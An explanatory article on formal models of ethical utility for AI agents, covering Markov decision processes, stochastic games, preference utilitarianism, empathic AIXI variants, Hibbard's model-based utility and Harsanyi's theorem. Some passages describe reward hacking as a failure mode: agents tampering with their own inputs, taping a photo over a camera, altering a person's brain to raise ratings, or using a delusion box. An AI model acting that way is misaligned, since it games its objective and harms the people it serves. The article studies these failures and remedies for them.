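# Formal models of ethical utility for AI agents that act among other agents

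## What does a formal model of ethical utility contain?

A formal model of ethical utility is a mathematical description of a choice in which an artificial agent ranks its possible actions by a number. This number is the ethical utility of an action or of the situation it brings about, and it depends on how the people and other beings the agent affects would fare. Such models belong to machine ethics, which *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes as the study of how autonomous systems can achieve ethical behaviour. The mathematics in these models comes from the theory of repeated decisions, and much of their moral content comes from the utilitarian tradition.

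A machine needs a more precise statement of morality than people do. People apply a moral principle alongside others and leave room for interpretation, while a machine applies it in one exact reading, according to Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. For example, hardly anyone rejects the rule "do not kill", partly because everyone may understand "kill" a little differently, and the agreement ends once somebody fixes its meaning. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, the paper from which Oesterheld (2015) cut the essay, adds that an imperative must be stated precisely before anyone can implement it. Engineers also have to verify a machine's ethical behaviour as well as produce it, yet according to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), philosophers wrote their theories with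 a human agent in mind, and the theories are ambiguous in what they recommend.

### A care robot with two residents

Suppose a robot works the night shift for two residents, Ada and Ben. At 10:00 Ada is in pain and needs a tablet, and Ben wants to get out of bed. The robot can help one of them every ten minutes. For every ten minutes Ben waits, there is a one-in-five chance that he gets up alone and falls.

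A *state* is a description of the world at one time, as detailed as the model allows. Here it includes the time (10:00, 10:10 or 10:20), whether Ada is in pain, and whether Ben is waiting, safely up or hurt. The *actions* are going to Ada and going to Ben. A *transition probability* is the chance that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. For example, going to Ada at 10:00 leads with probability 0.2 to a state in which Ben is hurt. A *history* is the sequence of states and actions from start to end, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot may never reach.

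The designer then gives each state a *utility*, such as −3 while Ada is in pain, −10 while Ben is hurt, and 0 otherwise, and adds up the utilities. The robot can attend to either resident first, and then goes to the other.

| Course of events | Probability | 10:00 | 10:10 | 10:20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada first, Ben does not fall | 0.8 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Ada first, Ben falls | 0.2 | −3 | −10 | −10 | −23 |
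| Ben first | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

The *expected utility* of a policy is the sum of the utilities of the histories it might produce, each weighted by its probability. Going to Ada first gives 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−23) = −7. Going to Ben first gives −6, so the robot should go to Ben first, although Ada is the one suffering at 10:00.

The example describes a *Markov decision process*, a model of one agent's repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) giving the immediate reward for that action in that state. Other definitions include more, such as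 the distribution over starting states and the discount factor in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Because T and R don't take earlier states as input, a promise the robot made to Ada an hour ago has no effect unless the present state records it.

The best policy follows from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

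$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

V\*(s) is the value of state s, the expected total reward from s onward if the agent always chooses as well as it can. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The sum weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and "max" picks the action that makes the bracket largest. An optimal policy takes that action in every state.

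For the care robot, R is the utility of the present state, γ is 1, and the calculation runs backward from the end of the shift. At 10:10, the state with Ada relieved and Ben hurt is worth −20, because his injury lasts through 10:20 as well. The state with Ada relieved and Ben still waiting is worth 0, and the state with Ben up and Ada in pain is worth −3. At 10:00, going to Ada is worth −3 + 0.2 × (−20) = −7 and going to Ben is worth −3 − 3 = −6, as before.

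Nashed and colleagues justify setting γ below 1 on technical grounds, because discounting keeps the total finite in a process that never ends. Discounting can also change the moral verdict. With γ = 0.4, the robot's options score −4.12 for Ada first and −4.20 for Ben first. This reverses the verdict even though nothing about either resident has changed.

The choice of states and actions also has such effects. Nashed and colleagues describe a power plant that sets its prices using a Markov decision process. If its model contains only a high and a low price, customers will sometimes pay the high price when a normal one would have been best. A finer model would fix this but require more computation.

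If the agent knows T and R, it can compute a policy in advance. Otherwise, it can use *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually estimates which actions lead to the most reward.

### Several agents

A nurse is also on duty and may look in on Ben, so the next state now also depends on what she does. The usual model for this is a *stochastic game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) defines it as a tuple (n, S, A₁…ₙ, T, R₁…ₙ), where n is the number of agents, S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i, T gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agents' joint action, and Rᵢ is agent i's reward function. When n = 1, the game is a Markov decision process.

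The robot's best policy now depends on the nurse's. If she helps Ben at 10:00 with probability q, going to Ada first has an expected utility of −7 + 4q, which is higher than −6 when q is greater than one quarter. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point that each agent's optimal policy depends on the policies of the others. An agent typically does not know those policies. According to the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it must either learn them or treat the other agents as unexplained noise in the environment.

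The tuple so far has no ethical content. Each agent has its own reward function, and no rule of the game requires the robot to give any weight to anyone else's. Ada and Ben don't have to be players. They enter the robot's calculation as *moral patients*, beings whose welfare or preferences count in the evaluation, only because a designer included their condition in the robot's reward.

### Rightness and ways of deciding

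The moral theory behind most of these models is *act consequentialism*, which holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, for everyone together, than any other act available to the agent. Its best-known form, *utilitarianism*, identifies the good with welfare. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain, and gave everyone's equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentialism* breaks the classic view into eleven claims, including that one should maximise, that values add up, that everybody counts and that pleasure alone is good. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others.

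A theory of this kind may serve as a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right whether or not anyone could use it to decide, or as a *decision procedure*, which an agent can follow. Most consequentialists intend only a criterion of rightness. The encyclopedia compares such a criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although no golfer calculates forces before a shot. It also gives the example of investing, where total return is the standard of a good investment but the best decision procedure may be to buy an index fund.

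The criterion and the decision procedure can conflict. If the care robot needed ten minutes to solve its equation, Ben might fall in the meantime, and doing the calculation would then be wrong by the utilitarian criterion. A fixed rule such as "see to whoever might fall" could do better by that criterion without the robot computing any utility that night. Formal models are used in both roles. Oesterheld says that his formula for preference utilitarianism, the view that what is good is the satisfaction of preferences, is not meant as a decision procedure for humans. The "utilitarian" rescue agent in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), by contrast, evaluates its formula each time it considers leaving its assigned task to pick up another victim.

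### Is a reward a moral quantity?

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and utilitarianism a sum of goods. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that the two are very nearly the same. Both the utilitarian and the learning agent judge a present act by the value of the future it leads to, and both treat the good as external to the agent. To avoid defining the good in terms of itself, the utilitarian needs a non-moral signal of it, classically pleasure and pain. For the learning agent, that signal is the reward. Roff concludes that such an agent is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, and that anyone who builds beneficial AI this way has adopted a moral theory, perhaps without noticing.

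Roff expects the theory's familiar problems to carry over. Robert Nozick objected to the view that only pleasure counts by imagining a machine that would feed a person pleasant experiences for life. Roff sees the same problem in learning agents that tamper with their own inputs to collect reward. She also doubts that criterion and procedure can be kept separate, because for a learning agent maximising is both the goal and the way to reach it.

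The structural part of the argument is right, since two of the encyclopedia's eleven claims, maximising and adding up, do come with the mathematics. But the Bellman equation sums over moments and possible futures, not over people. If R counted the metres the care robot rolls without hitting furniture, the calculation would still work, and the robot would maximise a quantity that is nobody's welfare. Working systems often maximise quantities other than welfare. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses utility to represent the agent's mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, and puts the ethics in a separate logical constraint on how the agent may carry it out.

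Roff's own illustration of act utilitarianism describes egoism, which she herself distinguishes from utilitarianism. In it, someone jumps a queue because she feels her time is worth more and skipping ahead will please her. An act utilitarian would also have to count the time of everyone she pushed past. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) separate self-interest from morality, starting by reading the reward as the learning agent's self-interest. Because what is best for an agent can be morally bad, they hold that a policy can be called moral only once morality has its own reward function.

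Calling a utility function "ethical" places no mathematical limit on what it can reward. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman in which an agent does not know whether baking people a cake or killing them is ethical. The problem's "true ethical utility function" assigns 1 to baking if baking is ethical, and 3 to killing three people if killing is ethical. The optimal policy is to ask which is ethical and then bake or kill depending on the answer.

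Roff anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in mathematics and ethics, and responds that game theorists took the notion from a tradition that goes back to Bentham. That history is accurate, but it doesn't establish what a particular reward function measures today. Some of the field's apparent consequentialism may also come from how papers are classified. When Vishwanath and colleagues sorted papers on ethical learning agents by moral theory, they counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms.

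Gabriel (2020), citing Roff, makes a weaker but more defensible claim in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, that learning agents will probably be easier to align with theories that share their maximising structure than with theories built on rights. Roff's more important point is that designing a reward is a normative choice, which does not depend on equating reward maximisation with utilitarianism. In the care home, scoring a fall at −7 instead of −10 would send the robot to Ada first. The formula in *Moral Rebel Agents* adds 100 for each victim rescued and 50 for each one the agent is carrying, and subtracts 100 for each death, plus points for hazard exposure and time. Someone chose those weights, and different ones would change which detours the agent makes. Learning the reward from human behaviour would not remove the choice because, as Roff says, inferring an objective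 from what people do does not by itself give it moral authority.

### What every model has to settle

Some of these choices determine whose interests count. The care robot's utility leaves out the nurse, even though the nurse may have to run. The rescue agent considers a detour only for victims within a set radius and outside hazard zones, so it never considers one for a person in a burning room.

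The model must then combine the interests it counts. One way is to add up the individuals' utilities, but Oesterheld points out that doubling every number in one individual's utility function gives that individual's preferences more weight in the sum without changing them.

The result also depends on which states the designer evaluates. Going to Ben scores better if the figures are summed over the whole shift, but going to Ada scores better, at −2 against −3, if only the state at 10:10 counts.

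An outcome is also better or worse only relative to a *baseline*. The rescue agent compares the state it projects with the current state. By that comparison, leaving Ada in pain until 10:10 does not harm her, because she was already in pain. It does harm her if the baseline is the relief she would have had if the robot had come to her.

Finally, the model needs a forecast of future choices, including the agent's own. The score of −6 for going to Ben assumes that the robot will go on to Ada at 10:10. If another ward is going to call it away then, going to Ben scores −9 and going to Ada scores −8.6, so the robot should start with Ada.

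## How can a model say who the other agents are and what they want?

The designer of the care robot knew in advance that Ada and Ben were moral patients and that Ada wanted her pain to stop, and put both facts into the model. In game theory, the description of a game also lists the players and gives each one a utility function. Oesterheld points out that the physical world has no such list. It contains only matter, and people are part of it, with preferences that result from physical processes in their bodies. He calls the usual approach dualist because its agents are separate from the world they act on. A model without this dualism has to determine which objects count morally and what utility function each has.

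### Preferences in a grid of cells

Oesterheld works with *cellular systems*, which generalise the cellular automata that some researchers treat as toy universes. A cellular system has a set of cells C, a finite set S of values a cell can have, and a function d that turns each state of the whole system into the next. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells are either alive or dead, and patterns of live cells grow, move and collide. Someone looking at a large pattern can't easily tell which parts are agents, let alone what they prefer.

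A *structure* is any finite set of cells and their values. If the care home were such a system, Ada at 10:00, her pillow, and the left half of her pillow would each be a structure. A history here is the sequence of all states of the system. It needs no separate list of actions, because the states already include whatever an agent does. A utility function u assigns a number to each whole history.

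To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines studying a very odd organism by putting it into different environments. If some quantity goes up wherever the organism is, increasing that quantity may be one of its goals. But entropy goes up almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so rising entropy is no evidence of a wish for entropy. Very complicated or specific goals are also less plausible to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis on evidence, captures all of this:

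$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

Here str@i is the event that the structure str exists at time step i. The prior P(u) is the plausibility of the goal u before anyone looks at the structure, and should be higher for goals with shorter descriptions. The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent would choose this structure at step i if it wanted to maximise u. The denominator makes the probabilities of all possible goals sum to 1.

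Nobody chose Ada's body, but Oesterheld defines the likelihood as if someone had. His reason is that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" in addition to the structure itself. He therefore treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "whoever chose this structure wanted to maximise u". This reverses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which one predicts what an object will do by assuming that it pursues goals rationally. The likelihood also accounts for entropy, because for any given goal, the likelihoods of all the structures that could fill the same cells add up to 1. If a million structures serve the goal equally well, each gets only a small share.

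The *welfare* of a structure is the utility of the history according to each possible goal, weighted by the probability that the structure has that goal:

$$U_{str@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h)$$

The value of the history h is the sum of these welfares over all structures and all time steps:

$$\sum_i \sum_{str@i} U_{str@i}$$

Suppose a pattern has only two candidate goals, to keep a neighbouring region filled (u₁) or to keep it empty (u₂), each with a prior probability of 0.5. An agent that wanted the region filled would choose this pattern with probability 0.8, and one that wanted it empty would choose it with probability 0.2. The posterior probability of u₁ is then (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. In a history where the region stays filled, u₁ is 10 and u₂ is 0, so the pattern's welfare is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. In a history where it stays empty, the two utilities are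 swapped and the welfare is 2, so keeping the region filled is better for the pattern.

With priors of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, both goals would have a posterior of 0.5, and the pattern's welfare would be 5 in either history. The result therefore depends on the priors, which Oesterheld considers ultimately subjective. He suggests Solomonoff's prior for P(u). This prior gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Calculating the likelihood also requires an exact account of rational choice, and decision theorists still disagree on what that account should be.

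### Does every structure count?

Because every structure has some probability distribution over goals, the construction needs no separate test for moral patients. Oesterheld expects meaningless structures, such as a random clump of cells, to have high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which give every history the same number. He prefers degrees of moral standing to a cut-off because, as he argues in an essay for Reducing Suffering, a threshold on a continuous scale such as intelligence would separate two very similar creatures just above and below it, while treating very different creatures above it alike. He ranks preferences by strength, with humans above mice, and mice above bacteria and inanimate objects.

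It is doubtful that the formula produces this ranking. A thermostat is well suited to keeping a room at 20 degrees, few other arrangements of its parts would do it, and the goal is short to describe, so that goal should have a high posterior probability. Ada's behaviour fits many partly conflicting goals, so the probability is spread across them, and the resulting average may change less between two histories than the thermostat's welfare does. Oesterheld concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the sum.

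Constant utility functions can also cause problems. They cancel out if the same structures exist in both histories being compared, but histories can differ in which structures exist. Suppose that the only plausible utility function of a rock is the constant 9. A history with the rock in place of the pattern with a welfare of 8 then has a higher total, although the rock wants nothing. To avoid this, the model would have to set all constant functions to zero.

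The approach is appealing because the designer doesn't have to write down any particular human value. The Reducing Suffering essay considers the common objection that a machine strictly following some moral principle would do something nobody wants, such as killing people for their organs. The essay replies that a preference utilitarian machine won't do something if nobody wants it. This reply works only if the formula makes the machine identify the right preferences and weigh them sensibly.

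### Trouble with the sum

In Oesterheld's construction, doubling a utility function gives it extra weight. This is a problem even within a single structure, because u and 2u are competing hypotheses about what it wants. They predict the same behaviour, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. A prior that favours short descriptions isn't enough, since "10¹⁰⁰ times u" takes hardly more symbols than "7 times u". If it takes ten extra bits, the prior falls by a factor of about a thousand while the utility grows by a factor of about 10⁹⁹. With ever larger multiples, the welfare of one structure can grow without limit. Oesterheld mentions in a footnote that utilities could be restricted to the interval from 0 to 1. This would solve the problem but leave open whether one person's 1 should count as much as another's.

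Structures that last longer also get more weight, because a structure enters the sum once for every time step at which it exists, each time with a utility for the same whole history. If two structures each have a welfare of 8, and one lasts for one step and the other for two, they contribute 8 and 16. Suppose Ada wants the care home to keep its garden forever, Ben wants it paved over just as strongly, and Ada lives twice as long from now on. Her preference then gets twice the weight. One could defend this on the grounds that she has lived with the question for longer, but that is less convincing if both preferences are about the garden after they die.

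The sum also counts overlapping structures separately. A pattern plus one neighboring cell is another structure. If that cell makes no difference to any goal, it cancels out of Bayes' theorem, and the larger structure has the same posterior as the original. Twenty such cells can be added in about a million combinations, and each adds another 8 to the sum. On an infinite grid, there are infinitely many such combinations.

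Oesterheld does discuss the difficulties with infinite sums. A sum may *diverge*, or fail to approach any finite number, or its value may depend on the order of its terms. For example, suppose a world contains beings with welfares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and others with −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on. Adding them in matching pairs gives 0. Adding two positive terms for every negative one gives about 0.69, although the beings are the same.

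Oesterheld's remedy is to compare two histories term by term and add up the differences. If the histories differ only in one century, and the structures that exist at other times don't care what happens in it, the differences for those structures are all 0, and the comparison can work even if both totals are infinite. But each utility function applies to the whole history, so structures from other centuries may care as well, and then infinitely many differences may not be 0. When the comparison gives no clear result, he suggests calling the two histories incomparable or about equally good. The remedy doesn't help with the infinitely many copies of a pattern, because if the pattern fares better in one history, each of its copies does too.

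### Detecting an agent from its effects

Oesterheld's formula requires a complete description of the world, down to the particles, but a machine has only its own observations. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) ask how a machine could find other agents in those observations. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every environment a program could describe, gives more weight to shorter programs that fit its observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run it, so researchers use it as an idealised model of general intelligence.

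AIXI may well conclude that its environment contains people with goals, but it uses those goals only to predict its own reward. Potapov and Rodionov modify AIXI so that its world model always consists of one program for the environment and one for each of N other agents, along with a guess at what each of those agents has observed and done. With N = 0, this is the original AIXI's model. A *universally empathic* agent adopts the values of the agents it finds this way and acts on them.

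To choose N, the agent compares the description lengths of different models. A model's description length is the number of bits the agent needs to write down the model, plus the observations given that model. A model with a second agent takes more bits to write down because it includes that agent's reward function and learning rule, but it may predict the observations better, so that each new one takes fewer bits. If a model without other agents takes 100 bits plus 1 bit per step, and a model with one other agent takes 400 bits plus 0.2 bits per step, the second becomes shorter after 375 steps.

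In Potapov and Rodionov's simulations of small Markov environments, the two-agent description became much shorter after some time. This shows that an agent can leave a detectable trace, but the test was favourable because they supplied the correct type of model instead of making the program search for it, and did not compare it with models that had the wrong values for the second agent. They also note that the second agent becomes indistinguishable from an ordinary part of the environment once it has finished learning and its behaviour is stable. By that criterion, it would be hard to tell a night nurse with a perfectly regular routine from a machine.

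A further experiment tested whether one agent can infer what another wants. The first, empathic agent repeated one action in a state for a while and counted how often that state recurred, then did the same for other actions. If the state recurred more often under one action, the first agent inferred that the second agent liked that action there. The second agent earned almost as much reward as when the first agent was told the second agent's rewards directly. It also earned more than when the first agent pursued only its own reward, though the first agent earned less.

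A robot using this method can't tell whether someone wants to be somewhere or is unable to leave. Ben is in bed every time the robot looks because he can't get up safely alone, but a robot that counted visits would conclude that he likes it there. Oesterheld's likelihood handles this better in principle, because it measures how well a structure is suited to a goal compared with other structures.

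People can also tell the agent what they value. In another of Potapov and Rodionov's experiments, the agent received a "social" penalty of −100 for one dangerous action during a training period. The penalty then stopped and the ordinary rewards changed. A standard learning agent went back to the dangerous action, with rates of 30.2%, 78.4% and 60.0% in three environments. An agent that stored what it had learned in training and kept using it as an extra reward had rates of 2.1%, 8.9% and 2.1%, about the same as an agent that still received the penalty. The stored values cover only what the teachers thought to penalise, so the approach assumes someone already knows which states are bad.

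Potapov and Rodionov leave open what makes something an agent, and they use the universe as an example of the difficulty. If modeling the whole universe as one agent turned out to describe it efficiently, the empathic agent would adopt the universe's values, whatever those might be.

### Utilities other than reward

An agent that cares about others must maximise something other than its own reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI so that it can maximise any continuous utility function over histories. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if the range of utilities still possible shrinks towards a single value as more of the history is settled. A sum of discounted rewards is continuous, and so are many functions that don't involve reward.

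Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can act once, at any time step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100, and waiting one more step always increases it, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

A history that breaks off also needs a value. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop making predictions, and researchers have often interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it instead as ignorance about what comes next. In the version they examine, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

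The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky action either gives 2 or ends the interaction, with equal probability. Later rewards count for less, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an ending means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If an ending means ignorance and the worst possible reward is 1, the risky policy is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the point where predictions stop tends to coincide with death.

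This generalisation lets a designer give AIXI a utility function that depends on the welfare of others, but it doesn't specify who the others are. The function is also defined over histories that contain only the agent's own actions and observations. Such a function can reward the robot for seeing Ada smile, but the robot could earn that reward by taping a photograph of a smiling Ada over its camera.

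### Asking a model of the person

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, addresses this problem by defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

In this formula, h is the agent's record of actions and observations, and q is its learned model of the environment. Each z is one possible course of events inside the model that fits the record, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if z is what happened. For example, if the robot's utility is 1 when Ada is free of pain and 0 when she isn't, and its model gives a probability of 0.9 that she is free of pain, the formula gives a utility of 0.9. Taping over the camera doesn't raise the robot's utility, because its model includes both the tape and Ada's pain.

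Hibbard proves this for a small example in which an agent scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable in the environment. The agent could use a *delusion box*, a device for overwriting its own observations. It never does, because it can infer the variable correctly 99% of the time from unaltered observations, but with the box on it can only guess and will be right half the time.

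The designer still has to identify Ada in a model that the agent built. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. He expects that designers can write specifications flexible enough to handle both cases, but gives no general method. The model can also be wrong. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head.

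For a utility function based on human values, Hibbard has the designers explicitly list the people whose values count. He doesn't ask these people to write down their values, because psychological research suggests they can't do it accurately. In one experiment he describes, men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many men readily explained why they preferred it.

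The agent instead uses its model of each person to rate a possible course of events from 0 to 1. Because the model is probabilistic, it may give several ratings, and the agent takes their average, weighted by probability. If the model of Ada gives 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.4, her rating is 0.7. For young children, the agent uses its models of their parents or guardians. In the basic version, the utility of the course of events is the average rating over everyone on the list.

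The agent can still raise its score by changing people, such as by operating on Ada's brain so that she rates everything at 1. Hibbard's solution is to have today's people judge the future. The agent shows its model of the present Ada a simulation of that future, lets her explore it, and uses her rating. Operating on the future Ada then no longer helps, because the present Ada would presumably give that future a low rating.

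The list of judges may be out of date. Potapov and Rodionov criticise an earlier version of Hibbard's design, in which the agent learns a model of humanity before it begins to act. They object that people with unknown values will still be born after that. Hibbard extends the formula so that people at a later time can be the judges, but the agent may already have influenced them by then. The list also leaves out animals, which Oesterheld's sum includes automatically. A model of Ada that is detailed enough to answer as she would may also be a moral patient, but it isn't on the list.

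### Weighting minds by their similarity

In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) considers a machine that makes everyone else miserable while convincing its user that they feel great. An agent whose compassion consists in feeling what others seem to feel would switch it on. Leuenberger's alternative, *universal algorithmic ethics*, is a theory of how much a rational agent should care about others' experiences. It doesn't rely on compassion and isn't meant as a method for building safe AI.

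Its basic unit is the *mind-state*, an encoding of a brain at one time that is detailed enough to capture how the person would act and how much pleasure or suffering they feel. The utility u(b) of a mind-state b is the pleasure in it minus the suffering. For someone whose current mind-state is a, the expected total utility is

$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\,u(b), \qquad w(b \mid a) \approx c \cdot 2^{-K(b \mid a)}$$

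where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces b when given a, and c is a constant factor. Leuenberger derives the weight w from the assumption that a simple universal computer running a random program generates a sequence of mind-states. A person knows their current mind-state but not its position in the sequence. Given that a occurs, states that a short program can derive from a are more likely to occur as well, and they get more weight.

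Here a and b need not belong to the same person. Leuenberger uses this to address what Sidgwick called the profoundest problem of ethics, whether it is more rational to be an egoist or a utilitarian. He considers the ratio of the average weight of other people's future mind-states to the average weight of one's own. Egoism is more rational if the ratio is close to 0, and utilitarianism is more rational if it is close to 1. He doesn't calculate the ratio, which would require approximations that don't exist yet.

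The weights are extremely sensitive to description length. If Ben's mind tomorrow takes 100 bits to produce from his mind now, and Ada's takes 120, Ben should give Ada's pain about a millionth of the weight he gives his own. The lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer, and Leuenberger suggests that researchers would have to agree on one.

The argument also doesn't answer Sidgwick's egoist, who asks why anyone else's pleasure should matter to him. In Leuenberger's theory, V(a) is the sum of the utilities of all the mind-states in the sequence, including other people's, and an agent is rational if it maximises V(a). An egoist would reject this definition of rationality, because Ada's pain doesn't become Ben's merely by appearing in the output of the same program.

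The theory has especially troubling consequences for artificial minds. The weight a human should give to a synthetic mind depends on how easy it is to extract that mind's states from a description of the physical universe, which depends on the hardware. Leuenberger concludes that engineers could build hardware that makes these states so hard to extract that the mind's weight approaches zero, and that humans could then exploit such minds fully. He argues that these minds would have no conscious experience, and that synthetic minds should have appropriate rights until someone has built such hardware and done the calculation. But the conclusion that they feel nothing rests entirely on the length of a program. If u(b) is strongly negative because a mind is suffering, storing that mind in a more complicated way would reduce its moral weight without relieving its suffering.

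## How should the agent combine the utilities of those it affects?

An agent that knows what Ada and Ben each want has two utility functions but needs a single ranking. The care robot got its ranking by adding utilities, and Oesterheld's sum over structures does the same. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that an agent acting for a group must add utilities if a few modest assumptions hold.

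### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, proves it for a finite number of outcomes from three premises:

1. Each person's preferences are rational.
2. The agent's preferences are rational.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

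"Rational" here means satisfying four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Any two lotteries are comparable, and preferences are transitive. If one lottery ranks between two others, it is exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Under the fourth axiom, *independence*, mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The third premise is a *Pareto* condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

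From these premises it follows that the agent's utility function U is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual utility functions:

$$U = c_0 + \sum_i c_i u_i$$

To see why, suppose that Ada and Ben each have a utility of 1 if they get help and 0 if they don't, and that an agent adds these up but also adds a bonus point when both are treated alike. Its utility is 3 if both get help, 1 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. In one coin toss, either both get help or neither does. In another, either only Ada or only Ben gets help. Each of them has a 50% chance of help either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses. But the agent's expected utility is 2 for the first toss and 1 for the second, which violates the third premise.

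The general proof constructs such a pair of lotteries for any agent that doesn't use a weighted sum. Write each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the agent's vector is not a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' vectors, it has a nonzero component w perpendicular to all of them and to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Start with the lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely, and add a small positive multiple εw to the probabilities. Because w is perpendicular to those vectors, the probabilities still sum to 1 and no individual's expected utility changes. But the agent's expected utility rises by ε times the squared length of w. The third premise rules this out, so the agent's vector must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' vectors.

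An opponent who thinks it matters in itself that Ada and Ben end up equal will prefer the first coin toss and reject the third premise.

### Weights and scales

The theorem does not determine the weights. Hänni notes that an agent that maximises the negative of everyone's total utility satisfies all three premises, since it is indifferent whenever everyone else is. A stronger third premise rules this out by requiring the agent to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone else does. Then no weight can be negative, but Ben's can still be zero.

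Preferences also don't determine the scale of a utility function. Doubling Ada's utility function doesn't change what she prefers, as Oesterheld pointed out, and neither does adding a constant. Giving Ada and Ben equal weights therefore means nothing until someone decides how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of his.

*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* suggests comparing different people's utilities by asking people which trade-offs they would accept if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. It also suggests using just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in an experience that a person can detect. Both are ideas for research, and neither gives a designer a usable unit today.

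A simpler solution is to put everyone on the same scale. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) suggest normalising the value functions of different agents when their scales aren't comparable. But this can give minor and serious harms equal weight. If each person's worst possible outcome is set to 0 and their best to 1, and the worst that can happen tonight is cold tea for Ben and untreated pain for Ada, then sparing Ben the cold tea counts as much as sparing Ada the pain.

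Avoiding comparisons of utility between people also has drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no satisfactory voting rule can turn people's rankings into a ranking for society. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, attributes this result partly to the assumption that preferences can't be compared between people, and suggests that AI systems may not have to accept that assumption.

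### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and Ada is indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100. Her utility could then be the square root of her welfare, since the certain option would give her a utility of 5 and the toss would give her 5 on average. Suppose Ben has the same attitude to risk, and an agent can either give Ada 100 and Ben 0 or give each of them 36. The first option has more total welfare, 100 against 72, but the second has more total utility, 12 against 10. An agent that maximises the sum of utilities will choose the second, so it isn't a utilitarian in the classic sense.

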